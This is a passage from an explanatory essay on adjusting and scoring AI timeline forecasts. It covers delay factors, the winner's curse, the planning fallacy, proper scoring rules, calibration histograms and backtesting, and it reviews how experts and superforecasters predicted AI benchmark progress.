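| Rail | 133 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.61 |
| Roads | 340 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.57 |
| Buildings | 112 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.68 |
| IT, all countries | 1,318 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.58 |
| IT, UK only | 36 | 1.51 | 1.78 | 2.40 |

The median IT project finished on time, but the mean overrun was 28% because some projects were very late. Readers who want the most likely outcome should therefore use a different factor from those who want to be safe four times out of five, even with the same data. The durations run to the day of opening, so a project that never opened has no delay factor. A reference class of finished projects therefore can't be used to estimate the chance that a milestone never arrives.

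The two IT rows are a bigger problem for anyone hoping to take a factor for AI from the table. Narrowing the class from all countries to the UK raises the median factor from 1.0 to 1.5, which is the difference between the face-value rule and a typical moderate discount. That increase comes entirely from deciding which projects count as similar.

Some evidence suggests that the method works when the class is well chosen. The UK government update reviews a comparison by Batselier and Vanhoucke of 56 construction projects, in which reference class forecasting beat two standard techniques. It was most accurate when the class contained only projects from the same company. The review recommends using at least 20 to 30 similar projects, and short-term predictions about AI can provide that many cases.

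### The winner's curse

Even if every forecaster is unbiased, the most aggressive forecast tends to be too early. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, worth less than its estimate. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example. Three options are all worth zero, and their estimates are unbiased, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The same thing happens in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Economists call this the winner's curse.

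The equivalent for timelines is picking the earliest of several forecasts for one milestone. Suppose the forecasters' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, so that errors by a factor of 1.65 are ordinary. The earliest of three forecasts then needs a delay factor of about 1.5, and the earliest of ten needs about 2.2. News coverage selects forecasts in this way because a startling date makes a better headline.

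In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) revised some of their figures but kept the finding that expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Forecasts of a single milestone are at the other extreme because they all share one true date, so any gap between them must be error.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the others in its group. Smith and Winkler do this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains.

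The winner's curse argument justifies a discount only for a reader who picked the forecast because it was early. The argument is weaker if the earliest forecaster knows more than the others. A reader who starts from a pool of forecasts has already moved away from the earliest one, so discounting again for the winner's curse would correct the same error twice.

Forecasters often make their own corrections, which creates the same risk. When *AI 2027* came out, its model put the median for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than Automated Coder, in December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. His date already includes a delay factor of about 1.4, measured from April 2025 to the middle of 2030. Applying a factor of 1.5 to the model's date gives October 2030, but applying it to Lifland's gives early 2033.

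These adjustments also differ in direction. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median in January 2026 was about 1.5 years later than the model's for Automated Coder, but 1.5 years earlier for AGI. He thought the model made the later stages too slow because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. A reader who assumes every published date is raw model output will misjudge both forecasts.

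British officials have a procedure for avoiding this. The 2020 transport update tells planners to apply its cost uplifts only to estimates that contain no allowance for risk. HM Treasury also reduces the uplift as a project team deals with the causes of delay. In its worked example, a specialist hospital estimated to take 28 months starts with a 39% uplift, which gives 38.9 months. After the team hires experienced contractors, reuses a proven design and investigates the site, the uplift falls to about 30% and the estimate to 36.3 months. For AI forecasts, the equivalent is to find out which adjustments the forecaster has already made and discount only for the risks they don't cover.

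### The planning fallacy

People underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they have a long history of missing deadlines. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy. Wishful thinking explains some of it, but they note that it often persists when people are penalised for underestimating.

They blame the habit of looking only at the project itself. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but at least one may well occur. If a plan has ten independent steps and each has a 93% chance of going smoothly, the chance that all ten do is only 48%.

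Kahneman and Tversky also thought that adding a "slippage factor" is rarely enough, because people pick an adjusted figure that is still too close to the original. This is a problem for the moderate discount. A reader who hears "two years" and chooses a factor of 1.5 because it feels prudent has probably stayed too close to the original forecast. A factor measured from past forecasts avoids this problem.

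It is less clear how far the planning fallacy applies to AI timelines. A construction project fails to open if any essential step goes wrong, but several companies are trying to reach the same AI milestones by partly different methods, and only one has to succeed. If three companies each had an independent 50% chance of succeeding by some date, there would be an 88% chance that at least one succeeded. Their chances aren't fully independent, since they rely on similar chips and research, but competition does offset some of the fallacy's effect.

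The planning fallacy applies more to some kinds of forecast than others. A scenario in which each step happens on time resembles a construction plan that assumes no delays, whereas a forecaster's median should already allow for them.

A delay factor should be applied to the same kind of date it was learned from. If events took 1.5 times as long as in *AI 2027*, they would arrive about 3.4 years after the scenario came out, which is only 1.04 times Kokotajlo's median lead time at that point. Applying the 1.5 to one of his medians would therefore add a year or more of delay that the evidence doesn't support.

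### Commercial incentives

AI companies stand to gain from short timelines, so it is natural to suspect their leaders of exaggerating. Planners have the same problem with promoters of large infrastructure projects. Flyvbjerg attributes inaccurate project forecasts to strategic misrepresentation as well as honest optimism.

A forecaster's motive for bias is a reason to check the forecast, but it doesn't show whether the right delay factor is 1.1 or 5. Company leaders' inside knowledge may also offset their bias. Todd compared their forecasts with recent progress and found them only a little too optimistic. Arguing from motive is tempting partly because it can be used against anyone, including sceptics, who also have audiences and reputations to protect.

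Flyvbjerg's method, reference class forecasting, relies on how past projects turned out, so it corrects for optimism and misrepresentation without anyone having to decide which was to blame. The same is true of a delay factor measured from company leaders' past predictions. The factor already includes any effect of their incentives, so adding a further penalty for bias would count that effect twice, unless the incentives have changed, for example because a company is about to sell shares.

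Another option is to argue with the forecast itself. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, does this with Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. The post defines the prediction more precisely so that events can prove it right or wrong, works out what would have to happen along the way, and concludes that it has about a 6% chance of coming true. It also gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. Readers can challenge every step of a discount like this, and after early 2027 they can check it against what happened.

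## Scoring forecasts and testing a discount rule

Anyone who applies a delay factor of 1.5 predicts that events will take about 50% longer than forecasters say. Testing that prediction requires a way to score probabilities and a procedure that prevents the scorer from choosing the factor after seeing the outcomes.

### Three scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty, so lower scores are better. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is

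(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.00 | 4.61 | 0.01 |

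The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident mistakes. The forecasters who gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 get a Brier score of 0.90, and someone who said 1% would have done only slightly worse. The gap between those two forecasts is much larger under the logarithmic score, which gives a forecaster who said 0% an infinite penalty that later successes can't offset.

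For a forecast of a date, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe it as the Brier score for "has it happened by x?", added up over every possible x:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of arrival by time x, y is the actual arrival time, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 once the milestone has arrived and 0 before. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next four years, and it arrives after three. The first three years add 0.56 to the score and the final year adds 0.02, for a total of 0.58 years. If a forecaster names a single date, the CRPS is the size of the error, so a forecast of exactly two years scores 1 year. Both forecasts have a median of two years, but the first scores better because it gave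 some probability to later dates.

All three rules are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 30% and reports p has an expected Brier score of

0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.3)²

Reporting any probability other than 30% makes the expected score worse. With the plain error |p − y|, the expected value is instead 0.3 + 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 0, so a forecaster who thinks a milestone has a 30% chance would do best by reporting 0%.

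Counting hits and misses has a milder version of this problem. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that this method treats all forecasts on the same side of the threshold alike, so forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score.

Proper scores can still disagree about who did better. Suppose one person predicts that a milestone will arrive in one year, another predicts three and a half years, and it arrives in two. The first person has the smaller error in years (1 against 1.5), but the second has the smaller error in the logarithm of lead time (0.56 against 0.69). Logarithms are the natural scale for testing a delay factor because a delay factor is a ratio.

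*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) raises another concern about the CRPS: a forecast scores well when the outcome falls near its median, even if the forecaster thought that outcome unlikely. For example, the two-humped mixture from the section on pooling, with peaks in 2030 and 2050, would get a better CRPS if the milestone arrived in 2040 than in 2030, although the curve is only about a quarter as high in 2040. The paper recommends always reporting the logarithmic score as well. That score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, and it ranks forecasters the same way whether time is measured in years or in logarithms.

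A score means little without something to compare it to, since some questions are much easier than others. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that scores are directly comparable only on exactly the same set of questions. They describe the skill score, which for a penalty with a best possible value of zero is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score) / (baseline's average score)

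Whether forecasts appear skilled can depend on the baseline they are compared with. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) covers 41 yes-or-no questions about AI developments on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.203. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the community's skill against that baseline was 0.19. But only 11 of the developments happened, and answering 27% on all 41 questions would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the community. The second baseline is too strict, because nobody knew in advance that 27% of the developments would happen.

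### Where the outcomes fall

A low average score doesn't tell a forecaster what to fix. A calibration check can. For yes-or-no questions, it means collecting all the forecasts of about 30% and seeing whether about 30% of those events happened. For dates and quantities, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, use the percentile of the forecast at which the outcome landed:

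u = F(y)

If a milestone arrives on the date by which the forecaster gave it an 80% chance, u is 0.8. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat.

*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) lists the ways a histogram of outcome percentiles can depart from flat. A U-shape means overconfidence, because too many outcomes land in the tails. A hump in the middle means the forecasts were too cautious, and a slope means bias. For dates, a slope towards high percentiles means that events keep happening later than forecast. A delay factor is the right correction for that slope, but not for a U-shape.

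Dillon looked at 16 questions that asked for a number and found that the outcomes' positions within the forecast ranges formed something close to a U-shape. Eight outcomes suggested faster or less safe AI progress than forecast and eight suggested the opposite, so there was no sign of bias in either direction. But only two landed in the middle half of the forecast range, where a calibrated forecaster would expect eight. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would get two or fewer there about one time in 500. Moving these forecasts later would have helped on some questions and hurt on others, while wider ranges would have helped on most.

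A flat histogram can also mislead. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked 69 resolved questions from a tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Taken together, the outcomes were spread evenly. Split by topic, they weren't: progress on benchmarks was faster than forecast, while growth in computing power and in the number of papers was slower. A single discount fitted to the whole set would have been close to none, and wrong for both groups. (Prieto doubts that some of the slower measures say much about AI. One tracked supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations.)

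Gneiting and colleagues discuss an artificial example of this, in which one forecaster always guesses too high, another always guesses too low, and a third is too unsure, yet their combined histogram is almost perfectly flat. They also point out that someone who only quotes the long-run average can be calibrated without being useful. They therefore prefer the narrowest forecasts that are still calibrated.

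*Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, warns that small samples need histograms with few bins. With 20 outcomes sorted into ten bins, even a calibrated forecaster will have at least one empty bin about four times in five.

Overconfidence is sometimes visible before anyone knows the outcomes. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers for 30 forecasts about 2027 and 2030, many of them as 90% intervals. One question asked what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Carlini reported in *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (2025) that the answers were so narrow that at most half of them can contain the true value, whatever it turns out to be, while about 90% would if they were calibrated. Carlini saw the same overconfidence across all the questions, and thinks it affects people who expect AGI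 soon as well as people who dismiss AI as a fad.

Any of these readers could have avoided being wrong by answering "between 0% and 100%", but that answer would have been useless. Gneiting and Raftery's interval score penalises an interval both for its width and for missing the outcome, so lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. If the AI beats 97% of participants, an interval of 60% to 90% scores 30 + 20 × 7 = 170, the full range scores 100, and an interval of 80% to 99% scores 19.

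### A backtest, step by step

A backtest measures how well a rule would have worked if someone had used it in the past. A delay factor can be backtested as follows.

1. Fix the list of forecasts before looking up any outcomes. A workable rule might be "every dated AI forecast in these five publications between 2020 and 2024".
2. Record what people knew on the day: the exact wording, the date, the lead time, and the latest value of whatever the forecast was about.
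3. Pick a cutoff date. Using only the outcomes known by then, find the delay factor that gives the earlier forecasts the best average score.
4. Apply that factor, unchanged, to forecasts made after the cutoff, and score the results.
5. Score the undiscounted forecasts, the no-change baseline and the trend baseline on the same questions.

Recording what information a forecaster had is hardest when the forecaster is a language model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a model's training data may include human forecasts of the same questions, so a claim that the model matches humans may be circular.

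The fourth step is needed because any factor looks good on the forecasts that produced it. There are few forecasts to spare for this step, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The AI Futures Project's early 2026 grading of *AI 2027* implied a delay factor of about 1.5, but by August Lifland and colleagues put progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, which suggests a factor of 1.1 to 1.4. A discount tuned to the first measurement would have seemed too heavy within months.

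The baselines show whether a forecast is more accurate than a simple rule. If Q is today's value and g is its recent annual growth rate in natural logarithms, the no-change baseline for a date τ years ahead is Q, and the trend baseline is Q × e^(gτ). Even if the company leader's forecast of an 80-hour time horizon in the earlier example had proved exactly right, it would have shown only that the recent trend continued.

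METR's time horizons began doubling faster in mid-2024, so the trend baseline depends heavily on how many years of data it includes. To avoid hindsight, that number also has to be chosen before the outcomes are known.

### Farmer and Lafond's test of technology trends

The best model for such a test comes from outside AI. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how reliably the trend in a technology's cost predicts its later cost. They collected yearly costs for products from transistors to beer and kept the 53 technologies that had clearly improved. For each past year, they fitted a trend to the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

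They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year's change is a constant plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The forecast error then has two sources. One is the shocks themselves, and the other is that the forecaster has estimated the trend from only m yearly changes and carries the mistake forward. Measured in units of the technology's estimated yearly volatility, the expected squared error τ years ahead is

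Ξ(τ) = ((m − 1) / (m − 3)) × (τ + τ² / m)

The τ term comes from the shocks, the τ²/m term from the misjudged trend, and the fraction at the front from having to estimate the volatility too. With m = 5, the formula gives 2.4 at one year and 60 at ten years. Taking square roots shows that the typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one. With 16 yearly changes instead of five, the second bracket at ten years falls from 30 to about 16, which cuts the typical error by about a quarter.

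The real errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but their squares were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond traced this to shocks that tend to persist from one year to the next, and added a parameter for that persistence. They fitted the parameter to the same errors they were explaining, which breaks the rule about using separate forecasts for fitting and scoring. This probably did little harm, because they fitted only one parameter to thousands of forecasts.

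Farmer and Lafond were more careful about overlapping forecasts. A forecast from 1990 to 2000 and one from 1991 to 2001 share nine years of shocks, so their 6,391 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests. To see how much scatter to expect by chance, they simulated cost histories of the same lengths as the real ones, ran the same forecasts on them, and compared the errors with those from the real data.

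Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias for horizons up to 11 years, so a discount on these trends would have had no clear justification. Beyond 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though the data are thinner. However, they used each technology's whole history to decide whether it had improved, and dropped 13 that hadn't clearly improved, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time couldn't have made that selection, and it removes some of the cases that a believer in stagnation would most want to include. Farmer and Lafond say their basic results don't depend much on which data they use.

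More elaborate baselines may not be worth the extra effort. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) repeated the exercise with Wright's law, which ties costs to cumulative production instead of time, and found it only slightly more accurate.

### Forecasts not yet due

When someone grades a set of timeline forecasts, some of the events haven't happened yet. Dropping those forecasts biases the results toward events that came early, because it excludes the ones that are running late.

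Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a perfect forecaster who knew the true probability of each of 100,000 events. The forecaster's probabilities seemed too low when graded before all the deadlines had passed, on resolved questions only. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, including 35 whose events had happened but whose deadlines were still in the future. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points.

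The effect on AI forecasts can be much larger. Of Dillon's 41 questions that asked for a date, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast. Those seven alone suggested that AI was progressing faster than expected. But when Dillon included the questions that were still open, events were, if anything, running late. The community had given five of the 41 at least a 75% chance of resolving by then, and only two of those five had.

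For yes-or-no questions, Lehmann's remedy is to keep only forecasts whose deadlines have passed, even if that means discarding some answers that are already known. Date forecasts often have no deadline, so they need survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines last. If an event hasn't happened after three years, survival analysis uses the information that it must take longer than three years.

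Here are six invented forecasts. For each one, the ratio is the time taken so far divided by the predicted lead time.

| Forecast | Status | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | Arrived | 0.8 |
| B | Still waiting | 0.9 |
| C | Arrived | 1.2 |
| D | Arrived | 1.5 |
| E | Still waiting | 1.6 |
| F | Still waiting | 2.0 |

The three that arrived have a median delay factor of 1.2. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, instead tracks the share still waiting at each ratio. When A arrives at 0.8, five of six remain, or 83%. B then drops out of the count, since nothing is known about it beyond 0.9. When C arrives at 1.2, three of the four forecasts still under observation remain, and the share falls to 83% × 3/4, or about 62%. When D arrives at 1.5, the share falls below half, to 62% × 2/3, or about 42%. The median delay factor is therefore 1.5, and the estimate requires no assumption about whether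 E and F will ever arrive.

The logarithmic score also works for open forecasts. If a forecaster gave an event an 80% chance of happening by today and it hasn't, the score so far is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6.

Lehmann cautions that survival analysis usually deals with a population, whereas forecasts can concern completely unrelated events. The estimate above is meaningful only to the extent that the six forecasts are similar. It also assumes that recent forecasts, which are the most likely to still be open, are about as good as older ones.

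### Questions that move together

A single burst of progress could settle most of 30 AI questions in the same year, so they don't count as 30 separate tests. If the forecaster's errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.3, then the 30 questions carry about as much information as three independent ones, according to the formula in the section on pooling.

On the 41 yes-or-no questions, the Metaculus community expected about 17 developments to happen, and 11 did. Dillon calculated a 2.5% chance of so few happening if the forecasts were right and the questions were independent. The true chance is higher because AI progress affects many of the questions at once, so Dillon treats the result as weak evidence that forecasters expected too much.

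Correlation between questions also lets forecasters win contests by gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of forecasting American politics in 2025 from 2023. A forecaster who picks one winner of the presidential election and answers every other question accordingly has an even chance of scoring very well. In the extreme case, where every answer depends on one coin flip, an honest 50% on each question earns a Brier score of 0.25, while the gambler gets 0 or 1. The gambler does worse on average but ranks first half the time. One spectacular year is therefore weak evidence of how well an AI optimist or sceptic will forecast the next.

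### Famous predictions and flexible wording

Graders tend to collect predictions that people remember. *2025 in AI predictions* found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI's advances. Its author warns of a selection effect, because people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. A delay factor learned from such a list might work for the next bold prediction in the news, but it would be too large for a survey median or a forecast from a careful model.

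Even when the list is fair, ambiguous wording can make a claim hard to score. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which includes a claim about AI companies keeping their methods and models secret. The claim still holds if it means only that the very best models stay proprietary. The scorecard marks it down on a broader reading, because the essay's policy conclusions depend on the broader claim. Both readings are defensible, so scorers need to set the criteria before the outcome is known.

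The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, does much better than most. Each edition contains up to ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following edition grades them as hits, partials or misses, with reasons. Of 69 predictions graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count, 57% if partials count as half, and 67% if partials count as hits.

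How partials are counted matters more for a single year. The 2024 predictions produced five hits, two partials and three misses, and the 2025 predictions produced two hits, five partials and three misses. Accuracy fell from 50% to 20% counting only full hits, but stayed at 70% counting partials as hits.

The reasons published in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) show how much judgement goes into each grade. One 2021 prediction was that a new type of image-recognition model would match the record accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters. It counts as a hit, although the model reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. Two predictions from 2023 had not come true when the grades came out. One got a partial because there was "still time", while the other got a miss with the remark "let's give it another year".

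We can't tell from these percentages whether the authors are good forecasters, because they didn't attach probabilities to their predictions. Their calibration at 48% would be excellent if they privately gave each prediction a 50% chance, but very poor if they gave each 90%. They reasonably argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, since most of their predictions are about unusual events, but nobody can calculate their skill without a baseline on the same questions.

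Hit-or-miss grades also omit the timing information needed to calculate a delay factor. The forecasters say their misses are more often about timing than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China within a year. It didn't, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The delay factor was at most about 4 relative to the one-year deadline, yet the prediction has the same grade as one that never came true.

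## How experts and superforecasters have done

Well over a hundred AI forecasts by experts and superforecasters have now come due. Since about 2021, most of these forecasters have underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve, so a delay factor fitted to their forecasts of benchmark scores would be below 1. They overestimated progress in some other areas, such as robotics and computing power, and one early survey got the overall pace about right.

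### Surveys before ChatGPT

The earliest predictions are now mainly of historical interest. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts' dates looked much like other people's. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, describes a similar pattern called Platt's Law, after Charles Platt's observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Thirty years is soon enough to interest an audience and long enough that the forecaster will probably have retired.

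In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, beating people at the video game Angry Birds and writing a school history essay. The scientists estimated how many years it would be until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if a leading lab would need less than a year to build an AI that could do it.

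Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the forecasts six and a half years after the survey. Levermore allowed a year for a lab to do the work, so compared what AI had publicly achieved with what the scientists had expected within five and a half years. They had expected about nine of the 32 milestones, and Levermore judged that ten had been met. Some of those judgments were subjective, so Levermore gave a 90% interval of 7 to 15 for the number met.

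The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. Answering 28% for every task, which also implies nine milestones, would have scored 0.22, so the scientists had only some skill at predicting which tasks would come first. They underestimated AI in writing and coding and overestimated it in games and robotics.

Levermore also tested what would have happened if every lead time had been longer or shorter, which amounts to trying different delay factors.

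| Change to every lead time | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| None | 0.19 |
| Divided by 1.2 | 0.21 |
| Divided by 1.5 | 0.26 |

A moderate discount would have made these forecasts less accurate. Levermore's summary swaps the top and bottom scores, but this doesn't change the conclusion. The scores are rough because Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the scientists had given. For example, if they put the 50% date five years away, the forecast counted as 50%. Multiplying the wait by 1.2 moved that date to six years away, past the cutoff, so the forecast counted as only 10%.

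This record looked less impressive after Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022, with the same wording and about 740 researchers. Alexander counted nine milestones that arrived earlier than the new median forecasts and none that arrived later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did.

Part of this test was unfair, because AI had already reached several of the milestones when the survey went out. For example, a program had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the researchers predicted that milestone for 2027. The five milestones that ChatGPT met three months after the survey closed are a better test. The researchers had expected them to take four to ten years, so the delay factors were about 0.03 to 0.06.

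The two surveys drew on the same kind of researcher, and their results differed so much partly because the predicted lead times shrank by less than the six years between the surveys. If the forecasters had learned nothing new in that time, their predicted dates should have stayed the same, but the typical date moved three years later. In 2016 they expected an AI to write a good history essay in 2023, which was exactly right, but in 2022 they expected it in 2025. Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds about right for a hard problem. If so, the 2016 survey was partly lucky, and nobody could have known that from its Brier score.

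AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues.

### Two contests on benchmarks

In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group launched a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. The forecasters, who competed for prizes on the website Hypermind, gave probability distributions for June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The first results came in a year after the launch.

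| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions from many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. From a starting score of 6.9%, progress on MATH was 3.3 times as fast as predicted on the logarithmic measure. The forecasters had expected a MATH score of 52% in 2025, which Steinhardt had found startlingly high, and AI nearly reached it three years early.

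The forecasters had some excuses. The prizes came to about $80 per person for each benchmark over four years, and the website limited how wide some of their distributions could be. The record MATH score came out on the day the question resolved, so a one-day delay would have made the miss look much smaller. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, for a MATH forecast without the website's limits. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50% by 2026, and AI passed 50% in 2022.

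The larger Metaculus tournament, which Prieto analysed for Open Philanthropy (2023), ran over roughly the same period. Its 111 questions had deadlines from six months to more than six years away, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of AI papers (see the section on scoring). Pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners had pushed up the price of graphics chips, which probably explains some of the error on computing power.

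The tournament's scores also suggest that AI is hard to forecast. Metaculus uses a version of the logarithmic score in which higher is better and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range gets zero. The combined forecasts averaged 0.70 in this tournament, compared with 2.17 for all questions on the site that asked for a number or a date. Longer waits may explain some of that gap, because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before anyone knew the answer. But within the tournament, forecasts about two years ahead did no worse than those less than a year ahead.

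Most of these questions resolved before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They are evidence about what forecasters missed then, and today's forecasters have had years to learn from those misses.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on particular dangers to humanity. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its four stages rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast better. The questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and some ran to the end of the century.

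By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table lists the average probability each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
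| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast received a logarithmic penalty of 3.8 and the experts' received 2.5, while a forecast of 50% would have received 0.7. These four outcomes aren't independent, because the same language models drove all of them. It's fair to conclude that both groups made one big error, which was to underestimate how fast language models would improve, and that the superforecasters underestimated it by more.

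Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. In 2024, for example, machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more progress in both fields, so their better results on AI don't show that they forecast better in general.

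Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of tournament participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse. They were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat either the no-change or the trend baseline. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast would have been very inaccurate for the AI benchmarks, however.

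Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters could have. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change baseline, but it didn't beat the trend baseline. So when a quantity has a clear trend, extending that trend could be about as accurate as assembling a panel.

The organisers had also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views on long-term risk to trust. They split participants into quartiles by accuracy and compared how likely each group thought various disasters were by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. The test used only 38 questions, many unrelated to AI, so it could have missed a modest link.

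The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so their answers are more considered than those in most polls.

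The panel has also been too slow on the capability questions for which results are available.

| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-style mathematics problems | Experts: 75% by 2030; public: 50% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% just after the survey closed in December 2025 |
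| Time horizon at an 80% success rate | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath and revenue outcomes come from Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025. The FrontierMath miss is the most striking, because only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and AI passed 90% more than three years early.

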